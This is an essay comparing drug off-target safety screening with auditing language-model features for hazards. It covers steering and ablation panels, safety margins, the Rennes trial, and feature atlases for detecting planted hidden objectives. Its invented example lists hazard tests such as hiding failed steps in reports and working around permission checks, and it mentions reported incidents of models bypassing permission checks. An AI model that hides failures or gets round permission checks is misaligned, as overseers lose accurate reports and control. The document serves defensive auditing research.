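The usual problem in drug development is unintended harm. An allergy drug can disturb the heart, for example, because a molecule that fits one protein often fits others. *How Reliable Are Ligand-Centric Methods for Target Fishing?* reports an average of eight known target proteins per approved drug, although at least half have no more than three. Chemists can't reliably predict unwanted targets from a compound's structure, so laboratories test new compounds against a safety panel, a fixed list of proteins linked to known side effects. Pharmacologists call this testing secondary pharmacology.

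### From the first screen to a decision

The laboratory exposes each protein in its panel to the compound at one high concentration, often 10 micromolar (µM, millionths of a mole per litre). In a binding assay, the protein holds a labelled substance, and the laboratory measures how much of it the compound displaces. A change of more than 50% normally counts as a hit. The laboratory then tests each hit at several concentrations, plots effect against concentration and reads off the AC50, the concentration at which the compound produces half of its maximal effect. In *Structure-based discovery of highly bioavailable, covalent, broad-spectrum coronavirus MPro inhibitors*, a contractor followed this routine with about 50 receptors and enzymes, using five concentrations for each hit.

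*Next generation risk assessment*, a safety study of a cosmetic ingredient, also follows up weaker responses, between 25 and 50%. The researchers ran 83 assays on salicylic acid, which the body forms from the ingredient. The strongest response was a 25.4% inhibition of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger between nerve cells. In the follow-up, salicylic acid inhibited the enzyme by no more than 5% even at a hundred times the concentration, so the first result was probably noise. The first screen also detected no effect on the COX enzymes, which aspirin blocks, although earlier studies had found that salicylic acid inhibits them very weakly. One of them responded, by 29%, only when the researchers raised the concentration to 10,000 µM. A clean first screen therefore means there was no large effect at the concentration used.

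An AC50 means little until we know how much of the drug reaches the protein. Developers start from Cmax, the peak concentration in a patient's blood plasma, and leave out the part that sticks to plasma proteins, because only unbound drug can act on a target:

free Cmax = total Cmax × (1 − share bound to plasma proteins)

safety margin = AC50 / free Cmax

Suppose an off-target effect has an AC50 of 2 µM and the drug peaks at 0.4 µM in plasma, with 95% of it bound. The free Cmax is 0.02 µM and the safety margin is 100, so the effect probably won't appear at normal doses. With a margin of 1, patients would have enough free drug in their blood to produce half the maximal effect. Before the first human trial, researchers can only predict the free Cmax.

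If the margin is small, chemists can try to redesign the molecule so it no longer fits the off-target protein. If that fails, or if the side effect would be mild and easy to notice, the developers may go ahead and monitor for it. For instance, *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that activity on a protein linked to bleeding could prompt extra clotting tests in later studies. A compound with large margins normally proceeds without special measures.

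### What is on the panel

Bowes, Brown and colleagues (2012), scientists from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer, proposed the best-known panel in *Reducing safety-related drug attrition*. They recommended 44 targets: 24 receptors in the cell membrane, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two hormone receptors in the cell nucleus and one kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate to them). Eurofins, a testing company, sells an identical panel and did close to 70% of the screening in the studies that Maciag and Karamyan (2025) reviewed in *The Missing Enzymes*.

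Regulators leave most of the choice of targets to drug developers. According to Maciag and Karamyan, the only assay that both the FDA and EMA require for every new small-molecule drug is the one for the hERG channel in the heart. Drugs that act on the brain also need tests on proteins linked to drug abuse.

*The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), a survey of 18 companies, found that screening is now standard practice but that panels may differ substantially. In the studies Maciag and Karamyan reviewed, companies used an average of about 80 targets, ranging from 30 to more than 250, and academic groups used about 60. In *Analysis of secondary pharmacology assays* (2022), Scott, Dodson and colleagues examined 1,120 applications to the FDA to begin human trials. The most frequently tested target, a histamine receptor, had 938 tests, so at least 182 applications had no result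 even for that target. A claim that a compound passed its safety panel is therefore incomplete without the list of targets.

### Sunitinib and cefepime

The largest public test of how these numbers relate to real side effects comes from Novartis, in *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 1,958 drugs using a collection of 200 assays. The median drug was tested in 66 of them, at eight concentrations each. Most of these drugs are on the market, so the researchers could compare the laboratory results with the doses patients take and the side effects patients report.

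Two drugs in the database, the cancer drug sunitinib and the antibiotic cefepime, show why a hit at 10 µM is hard to interpret on its own.

| | Sunitinib | Cefepime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assays with an AC50 below 10 µM | 51% | none |
| Free Cmax | 0.0063 µM | 260 µM |
| 10 µM as a multiple of free Cmax | about 1,600 | about 0.04 |
| Off-target activities with a margin of 10 or less | none | six |

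Patients have so little free sunitinib in their blood that only its intended action has a margin of 10 or less, even though the drug looks alarming on the first screen. Cefepime looks clean on that screen, but 10 µM is a small fraction of the concentration that patients' organs are exposed to. Novartis usually tested up to 10 or 30 µM, and even 30 µM is only about a ninth of cefepime's free Cmax. To show that an off-target effect of cefepime has a margin above 10, a laboratory would need to test up to 2,600 µM.

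Sunitinib still has serious side effects, including liver damage, and the margins cover only the proteins in the assays.

Across the database, the median margin was 2.4 for the intended actions of drugs, 80 for off-target activities recorded in the four large published collections of results that Sutherland and colleagues searched, and 353 for unrecorded ones. Most off-target activities would therefore have no visible effect at normal doses. Still, 517 recorded and 684 unrecorded activities had margins of 10 or less and could matter in patients. The researchers acknowledge that a manual search sometimes turns up a report of an activity missing from the collections.

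The collections were also biased toward positive results, because scientists tend to publish the activity they find and leave out the tests that found nothing. Where Novartis found no activity below 10 µM and ChEMBL, a public database, had a value for the same drug and protein, 66% of the ChEMBL values were below 10 µM. This bias matters for claims that a compound is harmless, because anyone who searches the literature for evidence that it does not act on a protein will mostly find no published result. That could mean either that nobody tested it or that nobody reported a negative result.

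### What a cut-off of 10 would dismiss

At a margin of 10, a drug would have to be ten times as concentrated to produce half of its maximal effect. Even so, a rule that dismissed every activity with a margin above 10 would have dismissed many of the effects for which doctors prescribe approved drugs, which we know occur in patients at normal doses. Sutherland and colleagues could calculate a margin for 429 of these intended actions. Of those, 122 (28%) had a margin above 10, and 51 (12%) had one above 50.

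There are several plausible reasons. A drug may build up in the tissue where it acts, or may work when it occupies only a small share of its target. The assay may also make the drug look weaker than it is in the body.

The cut-off of 10 has a sensitivity of 72% for real effects of this kind. Since specificity can't exceed 100%, Bayes' rule implies that a margin above 10 reduces the odds of a real effect to 28% of their previous value at best. A cut-off of 50 could reduce them to 12%. These figures may not hold for side effects, because developers raise the dose until the intended effect appears but don't do this for unintended ones. Still, they are a good reason to choose a cut-off by testing it on known effects instead of picking a round number.

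Sutherland and colleagues expected margins, which divide the AC50 by exposure, to track side effects better than the AC50 alone, but overall they found the opposite. Limitations in the data may partly explain this. They had free Cmax values for only about half of the drugs, some of them from mixed sources, and their records of side effects usually left out severity and frequency. The case for considering exposure is still strong for a drug like cefepime, but across many drugs, poorly measured exposure can add more noise than information.

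### How firmly the targets are linked to side effects

A safety panel's usefulness depends on how reliably its proteins are linked to side effects. Three literature reviews list such links for 60 proteins, and Sutherland and colleagues had enough data to test 719 of the links. For each one, they checked whether drugs with the side effect were more active on the protein than drugs without it. They found no statistical support for 64% of the links they tested.

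The 64% of links that lacked support are not necessarily false. For 414 of these 459 links, a statistical model of the data estimated that a significant result was unlikely in any case, often because too few drugs acted strongly on the protein. The other 45 are more doubtful, because the data should have been good enough to confirm them. The results varied widely between proteins. All 15 links for one adrenaline receptor had support, as did 30 of 34 for a receptor involved in salivation, digestion and focusing the eyes.

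FDA scientists made a similar comparison using animal studies. In *The Translational Value of Secondary Pharmacology Binding Assays for Nonclinical Findings*, Rodas, Snyder and Racz paired 141 targets with organs and tested whether activity on the target predicted damage to the organ. They scored each of the 6,329 pairs by the probability that a compound with organ damage would rank above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The score was below 0.6 for 69.6% of the pairs.

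Most of these pairs had no reason to score well, since nobody expects every receptor to affect every organ. Comparing pairs with a known link to pairs without one is more informative. When the comparison was limited to pairs with a reasonable balance of positive and negative findings, and to results of at least 50% inhibition, 31.3% of the linked pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 19.5% of the others. The known links are therefore somewhat informative, but less than their inclusion in a standard panel might suggest. The assays mostly used one concentration and did not account for exposure, which probably weakened the result.

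### What the list leaves out

Maciag and Karamyan examined 85 studies of new compounds, published in two leading journals, to see how often the test panels included non-kinase enzymes. These enzymes are the targets in nearly a third of the known mechanisms of approved small-molecule drugs, but they made up only 11% of the proteins tested, and 19 of the 85 studies (22%) tested none. The true gap may be wider, because the review left out studies with fewer than 30 targets.

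Habit seems to explain part of this. The 85 studies tested 131 enzymes, but only six appeared in more than half of the studies, and these were the six on the 2012 panel. Neprilysin, an enzyme linked to dangerous swelling of the face and throat, appeared in about 10%. A standard panel makes results comparable, but it also leads everyone to overlook the same things. The list can be expanded, as it has been for kinases. The 2012 panel had one kinase, a recent industry recommendation has 20, and developers of kinase drugs tested their drugs against more than 220 kinases on average.

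Liu and colleagues at Johnson & Johnson built a much longer list from seven databases of human genetics and two of pharmacology. Genetics is useful here because if people with a damaged gene for some protein have an irregular heartbeat, a drug that blocks the protein may cause one too. The resulting "safetyome" has 11,713 proteins, linked to 22 organ systems. About four fifths of the proteins were included on genetic evidence alone. Ordinary panels have about 70 to 200 targets, or 0.6 to 1.7% as many.

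Those percentages exaggerate the gap in protection, because panels concentrate on proteins that drugs hit often and with serious effects. The evidence is also stronger for the 44 standard targets than for the rest of the safetyome. The list of 11,713 covers more than half of the roughly 20,000 proteins that human genes encode, so being on it is only weak evidence of a hazard. Liu and colleagues note that they did not consider exposure and that their list favours sensitivity over specificity. For practical screening, they propose a core panel of 500.

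They also considered publishing the opposite list, of proteins that appear harmless because no database connects them to any disease. They decided against it because such a protein may have a link to disease that nobody has found yet. For the same reason, an auditor should be reluctant to call a feature harmless just because it matches nothing on a list of known hazards.

### A panel for features

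An auditor could adapt this procedure by running a fixed set of hazard tests on a model while changing one feature. Each test would consist of prompts and a method for judging the answers. One might check whether the model gives usable instructions for a poison, and another whether it hides failed steps in reports on its work. The auditor would run every test on the unaltered model, then with the feature steered up, then with it ablated.

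Changing the feature in both directions matters because each direction can reveal a different hazard. Pharmacologists likewise distinguish between activating a receptor and blocking it. Drugs that activate the alpha-1A adrenaline receptor can disturb the heart's rhythm, while drugs that block it can make blood pressure fall when a patient stands up. Strengthening a feature might reveal that it encourages harmful answers, while ablating it might reveal that it helps prevent them.

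Unlike a drug binding assay, a hazard test on a model measures harmful behaviour directly, so the auditor doesn't need to know which internal mechanism leads to it. A binding assay shows that a compound acts on a protein, and the pharmacologist has to infer the illness from links that are often weak. The auditor still has to infer how the model behaves in ordinary use from tests on an artificially altered version, and that inference needs something like a safety margin.

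Let s be the smallest steering strength at which the feature raises the rate of harmful answers by a stated amount, and let a be the highest activation the feature reaches on a large sample of realistic inputs. Then

feature margin = s / a

The steering strength takes the place of the AC50, and the highest natural activation takes the place of the free Cmax. Some researchers already scale their steering in a compatible way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, change the activations x to

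x + α · m · d

where d is the feature's direction, m is a scale such as its maximum activation, and α is a factor that they vary. If m is the highest natural activation, the feature margin is the smallest α that causes harm. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge at an α of 10, so if that counted as a hazard, the feature's margin would be 10 or less.

Dividing steering strength by a feature's natural activation avoids the mistake of treating cefepime as clean. Suppose an auditor steers every feature to a strength of 100. This is an extreme test for a feature that never exceeds 3 in ordinary text, but it is weaker than normal use for one that regularly reaches 400, so finding nothing in the second case would give no reassurance.

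### A hypothetical result

The figures in this example are invented. The feature that responds to leases, bread recipes, code comments and football commentary peaks at an activation of 8 in a large sample of real conversations. The auditor counts an effect when the rate of harmful answers rises by at least five percentage points. Above a strength of 120, the model's answers turn into nonsense.

| Hazard test | Smallest strength with an effect | Feature margin | Harmful answers after ablation |
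|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding failed steps in a report | 20 | 2.5 | fall from 6% to 4% |
| Giving instructions for a poison | 96 | 12 | no change |
| Working around a permission check | none up to 120 | above 15 | no change |
| Revealing private data | none up to 120 | above 15 | rise from 1% to 3% |

The result for failed steps needs attention because the effect begins not far above the feature's natural strength. Ablation reduces the effect, so the feature probably contributes to this behaviour in ordinary use. Suppressing the feature, however, would make the model reveal private data more often, as the last row shows. The developer might instead retrain the model, or monitor for conversations in which the feature is strongly active while the model reports on its work. These options correspond roughly to redesigning a drug and monitoring patients.

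The poison result is harder to interpret. An auditor using a cut-off of 10 would dismiss it, but the same cut-off would have dismissed 28% of the intended drug actions in the Novartis data. The auditor could check whether 10 is reasonable by measuring margins for features whose ordinary effects are known. If ablation shows that a feature helps the model write in French, the auditor can measure how far above its natural maximum the feature must go before the model answers English prompts in French. If many such features need a factor of 20, a cut-off of 10 is too low. Nobody has published this calibration for hazards, so for now any cut-off would be a guess.

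An entry of "above 15" means only that the result was beyond the test's limit of 15. Sutherland and colleagues recorded inactive compounds in the same way, as having an AC50 above the highest concentration tested. Replacing such an entry with "no effect" would extend the claim beyond the range tested.

### How strong steering breaks the test

If an auditor steers a model hard enough along any direction, the model stops working properly. It may repeat itself or fail to answer the question, and a judging model may wrongly classify the fragments as harmful or count them as safe because they are useless. Cell assays have a similar problem when the compound's concentration is high enough to kill the cells, because all normal cell activity then stops, whatever protein the compound acts on.

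To reduce this problem, an auditor can check on harmless prompts that the steered model still gives sensible answers, and discard results from steering strengths at which it doesn't. The auditor can also repeat the hazard tests with random directions of the same strength. If those produce just as many harmful answers, the effect comes from disturbing the model and is not specific to the feature.

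The range of useful steering strengths may be narrow. Wang and colleagues had a judging model score steered answers on whether they expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. The combined score is low if any of the three is low. On a scale from 0 to 2, three small models averaged only 0.13 to 0.17, even at the best of six strengths. For most features, apparently, none of the six produced a good answer about the right concept. Choosing features by how much they change the model's next-word probabilities roughly doubled the averages, to between 0.29 and 0.40, which is still low. So a feature panel would often be inconclusive, and finding no hazard at high strength would be weak evidence that a feature is harmless.

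The denominator is also unreliable, because the highest activation in a sample tends to grow with the sample size, and someone who wants to misuse the model may find inputs that push it higher. An auditor should therefore include unusual and hostile inputs, much as a thorough QT study tests exposures above those of an average patient. The auditor should also label "dead" features "inconclusive", because a is zero for them and the resulting infinite margin would make the least-tested features look the safest.

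### False alarms and cost

Screening at one high strength before measuring full curves would save a lot of work. With 50 hazard tests of 20 prompts each, steering a feature once and ablating it once on each prompt takes 2,000 runs. A dictionary of 65,536 features would need about 131 million runs, compared with 39 billion for the coverage test in the earlier example. However, by the rule of three, 20 harmless answers rule out only rates of harmful answers above about 15%, so a screen of this size can find only hazards that steering makes common.

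Testing a feature at a single strength can also miss effects. In drug tests, the response usually grows with concentration and then levels off. A feature might cause fluent, harmful answers at three times its natural maximum and nonsense at ten times. Testing at two or three strengths would be safer but would require more runs.

False alarms become more likely as the panel grows. If each of 50 tests has a specificity of 95% and their errors are independent, a harmless feature has an 8% chance of passing them all. For 95% of harmless features to pass the whole panel, each test would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Drug laboratories accept a crude first screen because the concentration curves rule out most of the false hits. A feature panel would need a similar second stage, with fresh prompts, or it would flag nearly the whole dictionary.

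Testing only the features with clear names would save effort, but it may miss features that strongly affect the model. Wang and colleagues ranked 90 SAEs, trained on three models, by how well automated descriptions fitted their features and by how well the features steered the model. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features with the largest effects on the next word, the agreement fell to 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

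This comparison is between whole SAEs, and all the features used for steering had descriptions, so it does not show how strongly unnamed features act. It does undermine the assumption that a feature nobody can explain must be unimportant. Ranking features by their effect on next-word probabilities may be more useful to an auditor than the correlation, because it requires no names. The auditor could use the ranking to choose which unnamed features to run through the panel first, although a feature with a small average effect might still matter at a rare, decisive moment.

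### An existing list of hazard features

A list of hazardous features would more closely match the drug panel's list of proteins, and a partial one exists. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The features concern pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

To find features related to sensitive concepts, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible except that only one contained such a concept. They kept features that were active mainly on the prompts with the concept and labelled them automatically. With the best of three labelling models, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.33.

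An auditor could use such a list much as a pharmacologist uses a binding assay, by steering the unnamed feature in an early layer and recording whether any listed features in later layers became more active. A strong response would suggest that the unnamed feature could lead to a known hazard, even if the model's answers had not yet changed. The experiment is feasible because the listed features come from five intermediate layers of the model, but Weng and colleagues did not try it.

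Their own results show the danger of trusting a negative result. They asked the model what 20 pornographic websites were for, and three listed features were closely associated with its answers. But all three were almost inactive for OnlyFans, which the model confidently classified as an adult site. An English request involving the sexual exploitation of a child activated the relevant features, and the model refused. The same request in Hindi activated several of them weakly or not at all, because the model had failed to recognise the hazard, and it gave a harmful answer. A panel that treated low activity as a sign of safety would have passed the harmful answer.

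The list also depends on the SAE. In one layer, Weng and colleagues found 366 safety-related features with an SAE that used 20 features at a time, 1,160 with one that used 200, and none with one that used 2,000. A hazard feature may disappear when somebody trains a new SAE, whereas a protein stays on a drug panel whatever method a laboratory uses to study it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the list lacks features for deception, leaks of private data and self-replication, and that they tested only some of the features by steering. The list contains no unnamed features because the search began with concepts that people had already named.

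### Building a record of harm

Drug panels draw on a clinical record that feature panels lack. hERG is on every panel because people died from drugs that blocked it. The record also helps explain less serious effects. Some patients who take the sleeping pill zolpidem report trouble focusing their eyes, which its intended action does not explain. Sutherland and colleagues found that zolpidem also acts on a receptor involved in focusing, with an AC50 of 0.21 µM. This is a plausible explanation, and finding it depended on reports of the symptom from patients and doctors.

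Developers of AI models collect reports of harmful behaviour, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 occasionally working around permission checks. These reports could supply hazard tests for a feature panel, but they usually lack a record of which features were active. If developers saved that record with each incident, along with similar conversations that went well, auditors could look for features that are active more often in the incidents.

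In such a search, it would be hard to tell which of several features caused an incident if they tend to be active together. Pharmacologists have the same problem with receptors. In the Novartis data, 12 drugs that had been tested on both the glucocorticoid and the progesterone receptor caused symptoms of excess adrenal hormones. Eight of them acted on both receptors, so a simple comparison could not show which receptor was responsible. But an auditor can replay the incident with one feature ablated and then with the other, which a pharmacologist can't do with a patient's receptors.

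## Searching for effects that no list contains

A safety panel can detect only the hazards it includes. In January 2016, a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France, most likely because of an effect that no one had tested for. Chemists later examined the drug with a method that measures its action on many members of an enzyme family at once. A loosely comparable recent method for auditing language models separates what a model's features share with those of other models from what is unique to that model.

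### The Rennes trial

The Portuguese company Bial developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, mainly as a treatment for nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a messenger molecule that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Other companies had already tested similar drugs in people. Several had dropped theirs because the drugs didn't work well enough, but none had seen brain damage.

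The fullest account is the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), by experts whom ANSM, the French medicines agency, appointed. Biotrial, which ran the trial, gave 48 volunteers single doses of 0.25 to 100 mg. It also gave groups of six volunteers 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. Nobody had a serious reaction. Two volunteers on 10 mg briefly had blurred vision, but the investigators considered this irrelevant, and nobody on a higher dose reported it.

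On 6 January, six more volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. One went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning, before doctors had the brain scan results for the volunteer in hospital. Five of the six developed neurological symptoms, including headaches, poor coordination, memory loss and impaired consciousness. The volunteer who had gone to hospital first fell into a coma and died. Two of the others still had symptoms when they left hospital.

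Animal experiments had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely. In the volunteers, 5 mg was almost enough, so the last group, on 50 mg, took about ten times the dose needed for the intended effect. The planned final dose of 100 mg would have been 20 to 50 times the effective one. The planners had based it on the doses that animals tolerated, as the rules allowed, and did not lower it when the human data came in. The drug also accumulated. In some volunteers on 50 mg, the concentration in the blood was still rising on the fifth and sixth days. When this group started, the latest available blood data came from the 10 mg group.

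Before the trial, Bial had tested the drug on only eight enzymes other than FAAH. Three were serine hydrolases, FAAH's family, which has about 300 members. According to Bial, the drug inhibited other enzymes only at 50 to 100 times the concentration that inhibited FAAH. For PF-04457845, a similar drug from Pfizer, that ratio was about 14,000, and Pfizer had tested it on about twenty hydrolases. ANSM's committee thought that screening many proteins at once would probably have given Bial useful information.

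Even a ratio of 50 to 100 gave little protection at these doses. In the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the FAAH, and 50 mg is 200 times as much. If the concentration in the body rose at least in proportion to the dose, the drug could have half-blocked even the enzymes Bial had tested, as well as any more sensitive ones it had not tested.

### How the committee narrowed down the cause

ANSM's committee reached its explanation largely by elimination. A faulty batch was very unlikely, because all the groups had received the same highly pure product. A shared genetic trait was also improbable, because even a variant that 38% of people carry would occur in all six members of a group only about three times in 1,000.

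Excess anandamide probably did not cause the harm either. A dose of 5 mg already blocked FAAH almost completely, so a larger dose could not increase the intended effect further, and people who took 20 mg for ten days stayed well. The committee mainly suspected that the drug had inhibited other serine hydrolases or that a reactive fragment of the molecule had damaged proteins in the brain. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators also blamed off-target toxicity specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

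Bial had tested the drug on four animal species at very high doses, and the committee saw nothing in the results that should have stopped the trial. It found brain damage in three rodents and nerve damage in some monkeys, all at the highest doses. However, it warned that such doses cause so many abnormalities that someone who knows the outcome will probably find one that fits. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* notes that animals showed weakness and poor coordination even below the toxic doses. Still, the committee's warning applies to anyone who searches a dictionary of 65,536 features after an incident, because almost any incident will have a few features that seem to explain it.

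### Measuring an enzyme family at once

*Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) compared BIA 10-2474 with Pfizer's PF-04457845, which had caused no serious harm in trials. Activity-based protein profiling, a form of class-wide profiling, works for serine hydrolases because they all do their chemistry with the same reactive amino acid, serine, so one probe molecule can attach to most of them.

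1. The researchers treat one batch of living cells with the drug and another with only the solvent. They have grown one of the batches on slightly heavier amino acids, so that they can tell its proteins apart later.
2. They break the cells open and add the probe, which has a reactive end and a chemical tag. The reactive end bonds permanently to the serine of each active enzyme, unless the drug is already in the way.
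3. They mix the two batches and use the tag to pull out the enzymes that the probe has caught.
4. A mass spectrometer identifies each enzyme from its fragments and measures how much of it came from each batch. If the untreated cells supplied more than twice as much as the treated ones, the drug has blocked over half of that enzyme, and the researchers count it as a target.

Researchers don't have to choose the enzymes beforehand. Van Esbroeck and colleagues measured about 60 serine hydrolases, roughly a fifth of the family, in a human colon cancer cell line. At 0.2 µM, both PF-04457845 and BIA 10-2474 acted mainly on FAAH. At 10 and 50 µM, PF-04457845 had one major off-target, the closely related enzyme FAAH2, while BIA 10-2474 had at least eight, including several lipases (enzymes that break down fats).

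A short list could easily have missed all eight off-targets. By a rough calculation, a laboratory that picked three of these 60 enzymes at random and tested them at the same concentrations would have missed all eight about 65% of the time, compared with about 3% if it had picked twenty.

The table shows the concentration, in µM, at which each drug blocked half of an enzyme's activity.

| Enzyme | Tested in | BIA 10-2474 | PF-04457845 |
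|---|---|---|---|
| FAAH (intended target) | cell extract | 7.5 | 0.004 |
| FAAH (intended target) | living cells | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| ABHD6 | living cells | 0.081 | above 10 |
| CES2 | living cells | 2.0 | above 10 |
| PNPLA6 | living cells, 24 hours | 11 | above 50 |

BIA 10-2474 was about 150 times as potent against FAAH in living cells as in cell extract. Van Esbroeck and colleagues do not know why but suspect the drug accumulates inside cells. It was so weak in extracts that most of its off-targets did not show up there, and in extracts of human brain tissue the team could confirm only ABHD6. In living cells, the drug blocked ABHD6 at less than twice the concentration it needed for FAAH. The reassuring ratio of 50 to 100 came from the few enzymes Bial had tested, and ABHD6 was far more sensitive than those.

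To look for consequences, the researchers treated human neurons for two days with 50 µM of the drug, about 20 times the peak concentration in the trial. Of the 161 lipids they measured, 54 changed by at least 20%. At their statistical threshold, up to a quarter of those changes could be false positives, but even 40 real changes would be a broad disturbance. PF-04457845, also at 20 times its clinical peak, altered fewer lipids, mostly those that FAAH normally breaks down.

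### What the profiling could not settle

Van Esbroeck and colleagues state that their data do not show whether any of these off-targets caused the injuries. PNPLA6 is the most suggestive candidate because inherited faults in its gene cause degenerative nerve disease and some pesticides damage nerves by blocking the enzyme. Janssen (2019), in *Inhibitor selectivity*, adds that the time course and the apparent dose threshold in Rennes resemble those of pesticide poisoning.

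The doses make this explanation less certain. Studies in chickens suggest that nerves degenerate only when more than 70% of PNPLA6 is blocked. Judging by the researchers' comparison, the drug's concentration in the volunteers' blood peaked at about 2.5 µM, whereas blocking half of the PNPLA6 in cells took 11 µM. The drug could still have blocked enough of the enzyme if it built up in the brain, or if its long-lasting effect added up from day to day. Both are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

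Some later summaries omit this uncertainty. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, presents the effect on lipases as the cause. Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, call it a possible cause and say that the definitive cause is still unknown.

The method can also miss off-targets because the probe finds only serine hydrolases that are active in the chosen cells. Janssen describes an attempt to look beyond this family by turning the drug itself into a probe. The researchers added a small chemical handle to the drug, let it react with proteins from mouse brain, and attached a fluorescent dye to whatever it had bonded to. They found few proteins outside the family. However, this technique detects only permanent bonds, so the drug could still have acted on a receptor by binding to it loosely,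 as many drugs do. Experiments on human neurons also found three off-targets, including PNPLA6, that the work on mouse brain had missed.

Another experiment shows why it is worth looking outside the expected family. In *Activity-based protein profiling reveals deubiquitinase and aldehyde dehydrogenase targets*, a probe for one enzyme family bound almost as strongly to another, the aldehyde dehydrogenases. The experiment covered more than 1,500 proteins but did not detect USP30, a member of the intended family, so USP30's absence from the list of hits is no evidence that the probe does not bind it.

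### A similar experiment on features

An auditor could copy the design of the experiment, although features have no common reactive part that a probe could attach to. The auditor would run the model on a set of texts, once unaltered and once with the unnamed feature ablated, and record every feature in a later layer both times. Comparing the two records would show everything the feature changes in that layer, including effects that no list of hazards mentions. This proposal is untested, and much would depend on its details.

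The auditor would need a comparison. The lipid results were interpretable because the Pfizer drug showed what happens when a drug blocks little besides FAAH. Similarly, the auditor might compare the unnamed feature with a well-understood one that is active about as often and as strongly. If ablating either one changes 2,000 later features, that number is not a reason for alarm.

If an auditor tests 65,536 later features at the usual 5% significance level, about 3,300 will appear to change by chance alone. The lipid study limited the expected share of false alarms among its hits, and an auditor could use the same procedure.

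The 150-fold difference between cell extract and living cells is a reason not to test features in isolation. Reading a feature's direct effect from the weights is like working with cell extract, because it leaves out the later layers, which an experiment on the running model includes. But many of the later features that change in such an experiment will also be unnamed, and the auditor will still have to find out whether the changes cause harm.

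### The reference feature atlas

A method from July 2026 uses whole models as the comparison. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* starts with a panel of models that researchers have already studied. They run the same text through all of them and train one encoder to turn the combined activations into a single sparse list of feature strengths, z. Each model also gets its own decoder, a matrix Dᵢ that estimates the model's activations from the shared list:

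ĥᵢ = Dᵢ · z

Feature 60,332 in one atlas, for instance, responds to requests for help with phishing, secret tracking and other deception. It means the same thing in every model in the panel, although each model may use it to a different extent. Researchers therefore need to describe and check each feature only once.

To audit a new model, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same text, leaves the atlas unchanged and fits only a decoder D★ for the new model. This is a linear regression, which is cheap. It predicts the new model's activations from what the panel models represent when they read the same words. The remainder is

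r = h★ − D★ · z

where h★ stands for the new model's activations. The auditor then trains a second dictionary, an ordinary SAE, on r alone. Its features describe what the atlas failed to reconstruct.

The researchers tried this on five open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the model they had left out as the new one. The table shows how much of the variance in each model's activations the atlas left unexplained.

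| Model | When it belonged to the panel | When it was held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen | 53% | 73% |

The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral and 73% in Qwen unexplained when each model was left out of the panel used to train it. Even when the panel included them, it left a third to a half unexplained. Leaving a model out added only 20 to 24 percentage points, so much of the unexplained variance is not peculiar to either model. The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Another fit, to a version of Mistral with a planted objective, left only 12% unexplained on neutral text.

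Unexplained variance is also a poor measure of behaviour. When the researchers replaced each model's activations with the atlas's version, Mistral's next-word predictions shifted about as much as those of OLMo 2, a panel member, while Qwen's shifted about three times as much.

### Finding planted objectives

The researchers then gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives by adding small sets of trained weights. One version promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, another defended Ptolemy's astronomy, and a third slipped in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each version, they trained a second dictionary on the remainder from transcripts with and without the planted behaviour. They ranked the features by how much more active each one was when the behaviour appeared.

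A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the researchers compared this with two established methods, using dictionaries of equal size. An SAE trained only on the altered model put its first relevant feature at rank 12 on average, and a crosscoder, a dictionary that two models share, put it at rank 9. The feature probably ranked higher with the atlas because the atlas had already accounted for common words and stock phrases, which otherwise compete for the top ranks. The researchers did not retrain these baselines for Qwen.

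Neither baseline ranked the objective first, but an auditor who read the top 20 features would usually have found it with any of the three methods. The third method's bigger advantage is that it takes less work when an atlas already exists. Each baseline needed 400 million tokens of training for every new model, whereas the third method needed a linear fit on about 53,000 tokens and a second dictionary trained on 360 transcripts.

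To check that the features they found were a cause of the behaviour, the researchers suppressed the top six as the model wrote. The planted behaviour still appeared in 59% of answers at a strength of 14, in 5% at 15 and in none at 16. ANSM's committee noted a similarly steep curve for BIA 10-2474, which went from blocking almost no FAAH to blocking nearly all of it within an unusually narrow range of concentrations. When effects change this abruptly, a test at one strength can give a badly wrong idea of what would happen at a slightly higher one.

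### Why unfamiliar does not mean harmful

In these experiments, the auditor already had transcripts showing the planted behaviour and only had to find the features behind it. That is closer to the position of the chemists in 2017, who knew the drug had done harm, than to Bial's before the trial. If a hazard had arisen naturally and nobody had noticed it, the auditor would not know which transcripts to compare.

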